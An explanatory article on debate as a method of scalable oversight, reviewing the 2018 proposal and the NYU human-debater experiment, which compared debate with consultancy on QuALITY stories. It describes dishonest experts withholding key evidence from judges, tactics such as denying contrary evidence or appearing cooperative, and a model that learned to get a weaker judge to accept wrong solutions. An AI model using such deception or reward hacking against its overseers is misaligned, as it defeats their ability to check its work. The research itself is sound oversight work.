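# Human judges of expert debaters as evidence about debate with unequal participants

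## Debate before a judge who knows less than the debaters

In AI safety, debate is a procedure in which two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks an answer. The debaters are meant to be AI systems, and the judge is meant to be a person or a weaker AI system that could not reliably answer the question alone. Debate is one of several methods for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot check for themselves.

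Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or rank a model's outputs and training steers the model towards the kind they rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. If they cannot, the model may learn only to sound right. Debate is meant to help such raters by adding an opponent who knows as much as the first speaker and gains by exposing that speaker's mistakes.

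Experiments can test whether such an opponent helps a human judge. In the best-known one, reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), competitive debaters at New York University argued over stories that the judge could not read.

### The 2018 proposal

The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who were then at OpenAI. The paper describes a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. The agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to cover for the other.

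Irving and colleagues give the example of a judge deciding where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first statement and sure of Alaska after Alice's objection, each time because the judge lacked a fact that the next speaker had a motive to supply. The exchange leaves out most of what could be said about either place. But a strong debater picks the line of argument most likely to win, so the argument is that one line, followed to its end, is evidence about all the lines nobody pursued. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a champion's move but can read the score once two champions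 have finished the game.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a lying debater loses to a competent opponent, and training systems to win debates also trains them to be honest. More precisely, the hope is that both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

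Some support comes from complexity theory. Let the judge be an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If one agent offers an argument *x* about a question *q*, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) (is there an argument that passes the judge's check?), which make up the class NP. If an opponent replies with *y*, the form becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) (is there an argument that survives every reply?). Each further exchange adds more quantifiers, and with polynomially many exchanges the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

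Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below about a million, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob picks out such a half. Alice must then split that half in the same way, and so on. After about twenty rounds, they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. The theorem assumes perfect play and a judge who makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy.

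The one formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used programs rather than people. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued for different readings of it by revealing one pixel at a time to a third program, the judge. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the two programs chose the six pixels after committing to their readings, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

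In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) have since used debate to train a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to get the judge to accept wrong solutions. A critic arguing against each solution largely prevented this, but only under a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length. The central claim therefore depends a good deal on the judge and the rules of the debate.

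### People in place of AI systems

In 2018 no language model could hold a debate worth judging. Irving and Amanda Askell therefore proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that people play the debaters as well as the judge. Such experiments need no machine learning, so researchers can study the human judge, the uncertain part of the debate proposal, before models can debate well. Michael and colleagues were still following this plan four years later, using skilled human debaters as "a proxy for future, powerful AI systems".

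In real use, debate has to work without an answer key, because developers who had one would train on it directly. In a test, however, experimenters must know the answer so they can tell whether the judge got it right. The judge must not know it, or the verdict would measure what the judge already knew. Irving and Askell add further conditions. The false answer has to be plausible, and the full case for the true answer should be too long to fit into the debate. The judge also needs something to check, since arguing cannot help a judge decide how a coin landed if only the debaters saw it. Finally, the debaters should give no "tells". For example, inventing a lie may take a person longer than describing the truth, and a judge who notices the delay will pick correctly for a reason that might not apply to an AI system.

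Experimenters also have to assign the sides, because two human debaters left to choose might both tell the truth, and the judge would face no liar. Here the "honest debater" is the one assigned the correct answer and the "dishonest debater" is the one assigned the incorrect answer, whatever either of them believes. This differs from the 2018 game, in which nobody has to lie. It also means that an honest debater may win because the dishonest one is not yet good at lying, and more data of the same kind would not fix this problem. Irving and Askell therefore ask whether the *winning* strategy is honest, which requires debaters who have practised and who want to win.

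### Gaps in information, ability and skill

In all these experiments, the debaters have some advantage over the judge, but the kind of advantage varies. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?"

An **information gap** exists when the debaters have facts that the judge lacks. For example, two debaters look at a photograph of an animal and argue over whether it is a cat or a dog, while the judge sees only the single pixel that each debater may reveal. The judge is as clever as the debaters and knows what a cat looks like, so seeing the photograph would remove the gap.

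In a debate with an **ability gap**, the debaters reason better than the judge or have expertise that the judge cannot acquire during the debate, so showing the judge everything is not enough. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The judge could have every page and still not follow the proof. The debaters would have to narrow their disagreement to one inference so small that the judge can check its logic without understanding its terms. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy, and an informal trial by Irving and Askell suggests why. Experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding.

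There is a **skill gap** when one debater argues better than the other, as a lawyer with twenty years in court might against one in a first trial. In the terms of the 2018 proposal, if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute. A difference in technique can matter even when both sides have the same evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, took AI-written debates about detective stories and rewrote one side's speeches with devices such as needless jargon or fallacies. Across 369 human judges, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, which accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

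The New York experiment used a hidden-text setting, in which the debaters could read a passage and the judge saw only what they said and quoted from it. The debaters therefore had more information than the judge. Irving and colleagues had suggested using debaters who know more as a substitute for debaters who think better, because AI systems that outclassed people were hard to come by. The experiment did not create a gap in ability, because the same participants served as both debaters and judges.

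Experimenters try to keep the skill gap between debaters small. Both debaters have the whole text and are randomly assigned an answer to defend. When the debaters are AI systems, researchers can also set a model against a copy of itself, as Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did when they measured accuracy in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. People are never so evenly matched, although random assignment at least stops the better arguers from defending the truth more often than would be expected by chance.

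Other researchers have tried to produce an ability gap directly. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added mathematics, logic and science questions in which the judge, a weaker language model, saw everything the debaters saw. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) showed a strong model's debates on specialised scientific topics to people with no expertise in them.

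### Consultancy

Experimenters usually measure what an opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, has access to the text and argues for an assigned answer. The judge can ask questions before deciding. Experimenters commonly give the consultant twice the space of one debater, so that the judge reads about as much in either procedure.

The consultant's answer is right half the time by design, so that the judge starts from even odds, as in a debate, where one of the two debaters always defends the wrong answer. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore score 50%, whereas if consultants were right nine times in ten, that judge would score 90% without exercising any judgment.

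A second reason is that Michael and colleagues regard consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, which also requires a person to evaluate a single expert who may be misleading them. A real model might be right much more often than half the time, so Kenton, Siegel and colleagues think consultancy is probably a weak baseline.

### The QuALITY stories

Most of the hidden texts come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built to test reading comprehension in language models. It contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 English texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. About three quarters of the questions concern fiction from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books. Most of this fiction is science fiction, largely from the 1950s to the 1970s. The other questions concern magazine articles and other non-fiction.

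Hired writers, many with a background in literature or teaching, read each text in full and wrote questions with four answer options. One of the easier questions asks what a character named Russell fears most: being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone, or living forever. The answer is being lost and alone, which nobody could know without the story.

Pang and colleagues then tested every question on two groups of readers. Five people had 45 seconds each, enough to skim the text or search it for a keyword, while others read the whole text with no time limit. A question counts as HARD if most of the timed readers got it wrong but the untimed readers established a clear answer. Almost exactly half of the questions, 3,360, were HARD. Careful readers can still usually answer these questions correctly. When new readers answered a sample, their majority vote was correct on 89.1% of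 the HARD questions and 93.5% of all questions.

For debate, experimenters cut the four options to two, keeping the correct answer and the "best distractor", the wrong option that readers with no time limit most often named as the most tempting. Michael and colleagues used only HARD questions about Gutenberg stories. They dropped those that a reader could answer from a sentence or two, because a single quotation might have settled the debate. Since the stories are fictional, general knowledge helps the judge little. In 91% of the New York debates, the judge's opening estimate for each answer was between 45% and 55%.

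The dataset thus meets most of the conditions that Irving and Askell set. The facts the judge can check are verified quotes, which the software has confirmed appear word for word in the hidden text. Meeting these conditions limits the dataset to a narrow kind of question. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at Oxford, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that such tests have clearly right or wrong answers, while many real disputes do not.

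### Accuracy, the no-help baseline and calibration

Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge picks the correct answer. A judge who hears 50 debates and picks correctly in 40 has an accuracy of 80%. Guessing between two answers would give about 50%.

The benefit of debate is sometimes better measured against judges who get no help than against random guessing. Khan and colleagues showed some judges only the question and the two answers. People were right 60% of the time, presumably because the wording hinted at the correct answer. With debate, their accuracy was 88%, a gain of 28 points over no help, compared with 38 over guessing. Language-model judges went from 48% without help to 76% with debate and 92.5% with the full story, so debate closed about three fifths of the gap between judging without help and judging with the full story.

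A baseline can also be below 50%. Carro and colleagues asked people for their answers before and after a debate, on topics where about half of them started with a false general belief. Accuracy rose by about 16 points, from 41.3% to 57.6%, so comparing only the final figure with chance would understate the improvement.

Most of these studies also record how confident judges are, because accuracy doesn't distinguish a hesitant verdict from a certain one. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the judge is right. A well-calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence in each of ten verdicts is right in about eight of them. If only six are right, the judge is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

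The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where *n*ᵦ is the number of verdicts in bin *b* and *N* the total. Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts at 70% confidence and gets 42 right, which is exactly 70%. The same judge gives 40 verdicts at 95% confidence and gets 32 right, which is 80%. The first bin contributes nothing. The second is off by 0.15 and holds two fifths of the verdicts, so the error is 0.06. A low figure is no proof of a good judge: someone who always reports 50% and is right half the time has an error of zero and is of no use to anybody.

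When judges are also highly accurate, though, good calibration is useful because it lets a supervisor identify which verdicts to set aside. Khan and colleagues tried this with people who read finished debate transcripts. Discarding every verdict below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on those 94% of the time.

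## Competitive debaters arguing over a story the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues collected their debates between February and August 2023, after pilots the previous autumn. They recruited 19 people as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, each with at least a year of competitive debating. Michael (2024) said in a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that this was half the team. Six more came from the research team, three of whom had also debated competitively. The last was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning and argument.

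For each story, two or three participants usually read the text and debated the questions about it while the others judged. Nobody could judge two questions about the same story, because the first debate would have revealed part of the plot.

### One debate, step by step

The judge reads the question and the two answers, writes down a probability for each, and adds any first thoughts. Both debaters then write their opening speeches at the same time, without seeing each other's. After the pilots, the experimenters chose simultaneous openings so that the first speaker would not set the terms of the dispute. This order also meant that a dishonest debater had to write a convincing account before seeing the honest one.

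A speech can have up to 750 characters, or roughly 130 words, and up to 250 of those characters can be verified quotes. The software highlights these quotes in yellow, and a panel beside the debate lists them in the order they appear in the story. Debaters can also describe or copy out other parts of the text, but the judge cannot check whether they do so accurately. The average story had about 27,700 characters, so two debaters who quote up to the limit reveal 1.8% of it in a round.

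The judge sees the two speeches only after both have been submitted, so the judge can't tell how long each debater took. The judge can then write up to 750 characters to ask questions, request a passage or tell a debater what still needs proof. The judge also revises the probabilities, which the debaters can see, and either ends the debate or takes a small penalty for another round. From the second round on, debater A speaks before debater B, so B can reply to what A has just written.

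There is no fixed number of rounds. In some pilot debates the judge had no turn, and the debaters went on until both agreed to stop. They sometimes argued repeatedly over the same points while the judge had a basic misunderstanding that neither debater knew about. Honest debaters also tended to stop too soon, because they overestimated how strong their case looked to someone who had not read the story.

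When the debate ends, all three participants learn the official answer and fill in a feedback form. They find out who the others were only after that.

The judge must work out which answer the question writer marked as correct. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because honest debaters sometimes misread a story and a judge cannot always tell whether a debater has lied.

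### A debate about a spy story

One of the published transcripts concerns "The Cool War", in which a Russian agent named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans in Stockholm. Asked why he did so, the honest debater has to argue that Pashkov wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the dishonest debater has to argue that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. Michael and colleagues picked this transcript to show a debate that worked, so it illustrates the procedure but is weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

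The judge starts at 50% for each answer. The honest debater explains that Pashkov and an American rival, Colonel James, keep trying to outdo each other and have had surgery to look alike. The debater then quotes a passage in which the Cubans, arrested with a cache of small arms, complain that a fat little Russian framed them. The dishonest debater also has a good quote, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans just before the sale, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moves to 70% for the wrong answer, partly because the judge mistakenly thinks the honest debater's quotes never mention arms.

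The judge would have picked the wrong answer at this point, but instead asks the honest debater why an ambulance comes up in the quoted passage and whether the fat little Russian is Pashkov. The judge also asks the dishonest debater for the full text of the sale. The honest debater points out the words about the arms and explains that Pashkov needs the ambulance to change places with the colonel, who is in hospital. In another quote, Pashkov gives his hospital gown size as "short and fat". The dishonest debater calls the ambulance irrelevant and quotes the end of the sale, where the parties are friendly and there are cigars. The judge admits the mistake and now gives the right answer a 60% probability, but still doesn't see how buying arms got the Cubans arrested.

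In the third round, the honest debater quotes a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car. In a later line, an officer reports that the car contained an invoice for six cases of ammunition. The dishonest debater, asked again for the sale scene, quotes as much of it as the limit allows, including the moment when Pashkov slips the invoice into his pocket. The judge ends the debate 99% confident in the right answer, explaining that all the honest debater's evidence comes later in the story than that of the dishonest debater, who has not contested any of it.

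No single quote settled this debate. Pashkov's remark about disturbances is genuine, and without the later scenes a reader could fairly take it as his motive. The judge needed someone who knew about those scenes and wanted to bring them up. Another judge, who could question only a dishonest consultant about the same story, chose the wrong answer after eleven rounds.

### The judge's score

Michael and colleagues scored each judge with the formula

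*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better.

A judge who has continued twice, for example, has a penalty of 0.10. If the judge ends with 99% on the correct answer, log₂(0.99) is about −0.01 and the score is −0.11. If the judge ends with 99% on the wrong answer, the correct one has only 1%. Since log₂(0.01) is about −6.64, the score is −6.74. A judge still at 50% scores −1.10, while a judge who stopped at the start with 50% on each answer would have no penalty and score −1.00.

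Under this formula, judges score worse if they exaggerate their confidence. Leaving the penalty aside, a judge who is right four times out of five averages −0.72 by reporting 80%, but −1.34 by reporting 99%, which is worse than the coin. Statisticians call a scoring rule "strictly proper" if, as here, any report other than one's true belief gives a worse average score.

The penalty for continuing is meant to preserve the information gap. With unlimited rounds, a patient judge could have the debaters quote the entire story, which would take about 55 rounds at 1.8% a round. The penalty is small enough that a judge who is 90% confident should still continue if another round is likely to raise that to 92%.

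A debater's score is log₂ of the probability that the judge finally assigns to their answer. There is no penalty for length, because a penalty might lead a debater who expected to lose to argue badly to end the debate sooner. The experimenters ranked average scores on separate leaderboards for judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters. They paid judges by the hour regardless of score, so a judge's only reward for a careful verdict was a better place on the leaderboard.

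### Accuracy and length

When people did the arguing, judges picked the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The table gives the main results for these sessions. Michael and colleagues ran another 163 sessions with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants, and found no significant difference between debate and consultancy.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
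| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Characters written per round (limit 1,500) | 1,319 | 1,004 |
| New quoted characters per round (limit 500) | 362 | 402 |
| Share of the story revealed | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Even a perfect judge would not have reached 100%, because some of the official answers are doubtful. After each debate, the debaters rated from 1 to 5 whether the official answer was correct. They gave a 3, meaning that the evidence favoured both answers equally, in 10% of cases, and a 1 or a 2 in another 3%. Counting each 3 as an even chance, Michael and colleagues estimated that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%. Debate closed 80% of the gap between the 50% expected from guessing and that ceiling, and consultancy closed 56%.

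The true ceiling may be higher, since participants can sometimes guess what the question writer meant. In a debate about a story called "Rx", the question was about the specialties of two doctors, with the choices "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". The text gives their specialties as medicine and surgery. The dishonest debater said so at once, then argued that the question writer had probably meant blood and brain. The confused judge chose "Unknown" with 60% confidence, which counts as a correct verdict because it was the official answer.

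Michael and colleagues also report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies and needed 61% as much quoted evidence. The 68% matches the ratio of rounds, 2.7 to 4.0. But debaters wrote more per round than consultants did, so multiplying rounds by characters per round gives about 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy. By that measure, a debate gives the judge only about a tenth less to read, although the judge also has to stop and respond less often.

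Judges of debates were more accurate than judges of consultancies despite seeing less of the story, so extra quotation cannot explain the difference. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim is more credible when an opponent who has read the text had the chance to refute it and did not. No opponent checks a consultant's claims, so the judge keeps asking for quotes.

Both procedures look worse by average score. Judges of consultancies averaged −1.24, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by reporting 50% at the start. Judges of debates averaged −0.89, only 0.11 better than that baseline. Someone who was right 84% of the time and always reported 84% would have averaged about −0.63 before the penalty for length and roughly −0.75 after it. The debate judges scored lower because some of their wrong verdicts were very confident.

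### How large is the effect?

The ten-point difference comes from a small number of wrong verdicts. The percentages in the paper's error analysis fit 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies, which makes 130 correct out of 154 and 71 correct out of 96. The difference is 10.5 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.844 × 0.156 / 154 + 0.740 × 0.260 / 96) ≈ 0.053

or 5.3 points. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 0 to 21 points. An opponent may therefore add a great deal to a judge's accuracy or almost nothing.

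Michael and colleagues report p = 0.04, meaning that if the two procedures were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time. The same test on the reconstructed counts gives the same value. One more wrong verdict among the 154 debates would have raised p to 0.06, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The study was also small for an effect of this size. If the true difference is ten points, an experiment with these sample sizes would find a significant result only about half the time.

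When habryka (2023) posted the paper to the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, as *Debate helps supervise human experts*, one reader replied that the result was close to negative. The experiment had four conditions, counting those with GPT-4, and of all the possible comparisons between them, only this one showed a significant difference in accuracy, and only barely. The reader had not been optimistic about debate but had still expected a larger effect, and was glad that someone had run the study.

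Four conditions make six possible pairs. The Bonferroni correction, commonly used when testing several pairs, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here would lower it from 0.05 to about 0.008. The result does not come close to meeting that threshold. Julian Michael, the paper's first author, replied that the team had made no such correction, and wished there had been more data. Michael also said the main comparison was human debate against human consultancy, where the team expected a clear difference. A single main comparison reduces the need for a correction, but the case for omitting one would be stronger if the team had chosen that comparison before collecting any data. The team developed the consultancy procedure only in June, after four months of collecting debates.

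Michael also gave reasons why the experiment might understate the value of debate. The information gap was small, since a story takes about half an hour to read, and debate should help more as the gap grows. Consultancy was a fairly strong alternative, because a persistent judge could question the consultant for as long as necessary. Michael therefore thought that accuracy and length should be considered together. Human debates took fewer rounds than human consultancies (p < 0.0001), and the evidence for this difference is much stronger than the evidence for the difference in accuracy.

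The sample is small, but each debate took around two hours of people's time in total, so the 154 debates alone took about 300 hours. Halving the width of the confidence interval would require about four times as many sessions of each kind.

### Uneven data collection

Michael and colleagues developed parts of their design during the study. Debates began in February, but consultancies didn't begin until June. Some students joined or left between spring and summer, and some worked much faster than others, so the two procedures had different mixes of judges and debaters. A cleaner experiment would have assigned each question at random to debate or consultancy, with the same people taking part in both over the same months.

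It is hard to say which procedure this favoured. By June, many participants had practised judging for months, which should have helped them with consultancies. But they had practised on debates, and were still learning how to question a consultant. The experimenters held regular feedback sessions to help with this, and by then spent most of the session time on consultancies and GPT-4.

The sessions were not independent either. Each story was used in 2.9 human debates on average, and the experimenters ran some questions more than once, so the debates cover roughly 107 different questions about 54 stories. If some stories are easy to judge, several correct verdicts on one of them are weaker evidence than the same number on different stories. The confidence interval above does not account for this and may be too narrow.

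In an appendix, Michael and colleagues check how much these problems matter. They first compare the overall variance in verdicts with the variance within a single story or question. If the choice of story largely decided the outcome, verdicts on the same story would nearly all agree, and the variance within stories would be much lower than overall. The variance was 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall for human debates, and 0.19 within stories and 0.20 overall for consultancies. This is mildly reassuring, but the estimates are rough because each story had only two or three sessions.

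The second check allows for differences between judges. The researchers fitted a model in which the chance of a correct verdict depends on the procedure, on the judge's general skill, and on how much better or worse that judge does in that particular procedure:

*P*(correct) = σ(β₀ + βₛ + *u*ⱼ + *u*ₛⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The term β₀ is the baseline for human debate, βₛ is the shift from it for procedure *s*, and the two *u* terms are specific to judge *j*. The estimate of β₀ was 1.8, which gives a typical judge an 86% chance of being right in a debate. The shift for human consultancy was −0.7, which lowers that chance to σ(1.8 − 0.7), or 75%. The difference is about as large as in the raw figures, with a p-value of 0.0487.

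So the result does not seem to come from better judges happening to hear more of the debates. However, the model has no term for individual debaters and consultants. If the summer's consultants were better liars than the spring's debaters, consultancy would look worse for a reason unrelated to the missing opponent. Comparing the consultancies only with debates held in the same months would help to rule this out, but the appendix has no such comparison. The researchers have released their data (Michael, Rein and Bowman, 2023, *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*), so others can try different models.

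### Judges who also debated

All the judges had also argued for answers themselves, including wrong ones. They knew how people had written the questions and which tricks a dishonest debater might try, and they learned after every verdict whether they had been right. Michael and colleagues gave them this feedback to get as close as possible to how well people can judge with practice. It probably raised accuracy in both procedures, so it is a bigger problem for the 84% figure than for the ten-point difference. People hired to rate AI outputs, with no training in debate and no answer key to learn from, might do considerably worse.

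Judges also differed widely in skill. Everyone in the better half was right in at least 90% of debates, and the top two were right in all 36 that they judged between them. These two were Michael and Rein, who both co-wrote the paper, as Rein mentions in *All of David Rein's Comments + Replies*. The remaining judges were right in about 80% of their debates. Comparing that figure with the accuracy for consultancy is somewhat unfair to debate, since it leaves out the top two judges' debates but keeps any consultancies they judged. Still, it shows how much of the headline accuracy came from two people who had helped design the experiment.

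Rein takes their record as a sign of what careful judging could achieve, and guesses that more careful judges could raise accuracy in debates to at least 90%. Their perfect score is slightly above the estimated ceiling, at which we would expect two or three misses in 36, so they may have been lucky or the ceiling may be too low. Samuel Bowman, another author, was less hopeful about easy gains. In the workshop slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) called 84% "good but not perfect" and pointed out that it had already taken many months of intensive work.

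## A dishonest expert with no opponent

Michael and colleagues found that judges at New York University were right in 74% of consultancies overall, but that dishonest human consultants deceived them 40% of the time. Judges did much better with honest consultants, and if the two kinds were equally common, they must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones, slightly more often than the 84% in debates.

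Judges who faced an honest consultant therefore seem to have lost nothing by not hearing an opponent. Consultancy's shortfall relative to debate came from the dishonest consultants. With about 48 consultancies of each kind, the 28-point gap between them is more than three times its standard error, so it is a firmer result than the ten-point difference between debate and consultancy.

GPT-4 consultants produced the opposite pattern. Judges were right in 87% of the cases where GPT-4 argued for the incorrect answer and in 74% of those where it argued for the correct one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges often caught GPT-4 in a clumsy lie, or got it to make a good case for the other answer. An honest consultant gives no such signal, so the judge may remain unsure. The 13-point gap could be chance, because there were only 76 of these sessions and the gap amounts to about five verdicts.

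Judges also seem to have distrusted GPT-4 in general. They accepted its answer about 44% of the time, compared with about 64% for human consultants. Some of their 87% accuracy with dishonest GPT-4 therefore reflects this distrust, which also made them less accurate when GPT-4 was honest. Overall accuracy was 80% with GPT-4 and 74% with people. The difference is small because judges with human consultants were 27 points less accurate when the consultant was dishonest but about 14 points more accurate when the consultant was honest.

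### Evidence the judge never sees

Michael and colleagues read the 25 consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict. In 13 of them (52%), the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

In one example, the consultancy about "The Cool War", the consultant had to defend the wrong answer and kept returning to Pashkov's remark about favouring disturbances near the United States. After four rounds, the judge asked what a dishonest debater would cite for the other answer. The consultant replied that the Cubans are later arrested with the arms, quoted the beginning of that sentence and ran out of quotation space. The consultant added that anyone defending the other answer would have to "spin" this passage, but never mentioned the next lines of the story, in which the Cubans complain that a fat little Russian framed them. The judge's confidence in the wrong answer rose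 from 50% to 70%.

The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, neither of which concerned the sale. The consultant had typed out the scene where Pashkov pockets the Cubans' invoice, but not the later one where he leaves it in a stolen car. The judge finally gave the wrong answer a 60% probability and commented, "I think evidence could be being hidden here".

The suspicion was correct, but the judge could not confirm it. An honest consultant, asked for evidence against their answer, may truthfully reply that the story contains none, and a dishonest consultant can give the same reply. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the story contains a passage refuting the consultant. If consultants would deny it either way, the denial leaves the probability at 50%.

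Now suppose there is an opponent who would find and quote such a passage four times out of five. If the opponent quotes nothing, the probability that the passage exists falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17

The opponent's silence is evidence because the opponent had a strong reason to speak. Its strength depends on the opponent's skill. If the opponent would find the passage only one time in five, silence lowers the probability only to 0.44.

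In feedback sessions, participants advised judges to ask the consultant for the lines around a quote by line number, to request passages from parts of the story the consultant had skipped, and to describe a plausible case for the other answer and see how the consultant tried to disprove it. They also advised dishonest consultants to deny that contrary evidence existed or to appear cooperative. Appearing cooperative was useful when a judge began to wonder why anyone would have written an answer option with no support in the text.

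Careful questioning sometimes brought out the right evidence. Michael and colleagues expect this to become harder when the evidence is more extensive or the expert is better at hiding it.

### AI experts and hired judges

Khan and colleagues ran a larger comparison in the winter of 2023–24, using AI experts instead of human ones. Their debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model that later systems have surpassed. The model wrote 16 versions of each speech, and another copy that could not see the story picked the one it rated most persuasive.

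The researchers hired 30 judges through an annotation company and kept 21 after a trial period. They selected people who agreed with the other judges and explained their verdicts well, without using the correct answers. These judges had not taken part as debaters, and they received no feedback after their initial training. In both respects, they were more like the people who might supervise AI systems in practice than the New York participants were.

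The main test had 47 questions and produced 953 judgments over four weeks. Every session lasted three rounds and allowed 900 words of argument in total, with up to 150 words per speech for a debater and 300 for a consultant. Each judge read finished transcripts in some sessions and could question the models between rounds in others. In the finished consultancy transcripts, another copy of GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions.

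Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. The advantage of debate was clear when judges read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and only just significant when they asked questions themselves (p = 0.048). Being able to ask questions did not change their accuracy in debates. People with no help were right 60% of the time, but in a separate experiment with 24 other questions, so the 28-point gain from debate is approximate.

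The ten-point difference between debate and consultancy is the same as in New York, but is based on about four times as many judgments. These 953 judgments all concern the same 47 questions, so they are not independent. Still, a second experiment with different judges and experts makes it much less likely that the New York result was a fluke.

Khan and colleagues also looked for the cause of every wrong verdict. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Only 14% came from judges going along with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence. So judges usually erred because they saw real quotes that supported the wrong answer and never saw the ones that contradicted it. Judges also differed from one another much more when they faced a dishonest consultant than with an honest one or in a debate.

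### More persuasive consultants

Khan and colleagues made the consultants more persuasive, mainly by having the model choose from a larger number of candidate speeches. The consultants won more often, but judge accuracy fell because most of the improvement was in arguing for incorrect answers. The researchers' explanation is that earlier training had already made the models good at defending the truth but poor at defending falsehoods, so their arguments for falsehoods had more room to improve.

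The judge in this test was GPT-4-Turbo, which complicates the result. Let *h* be the share of honest consultants whom a judge believes and *d* the share of dishonest ones. When consultants are right half the time,

accuracy = ½ + ½(*h* − *d*)

For the human consultants in New York, *h* was about 0.88 and *d* was 0.40, which gives the reported accuracy of 74%. A judge who believes consultants 90% of the time overall can be right at most 60% of the time, when *h* = 1 and *d* = 0.8.

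Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. They therefore trained their own copy of GPT-4-Turbo on earlier verdicts to make it less agreeable. When they trained consultants to persuade this judge, the consultants won more often, but accuracy showed no clear trend. At least part of the decline in accuracy that Khan and colleagues found may therefore come from an overly agreeable judge.

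Khan and colleagues also collected 519 human judgments of sessions with weaker models. As consultants, these models were less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo, and the judges' accuracy differed less between honest and dishonest consultants. This fits the idea that better consultants are more dangerous when they lie, though the comparison covers only a few models.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

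The New York experiment was the first to use consultancy as a baseline, as Michael mentioned in the 2024 talk, and later studies adopted it. The main objection is that half of the consultants have to argue for the wrong answer, which makes the baseline easy to beat. Beating it is still informative, but Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that it shows only that judges do better when they always hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side half the time.

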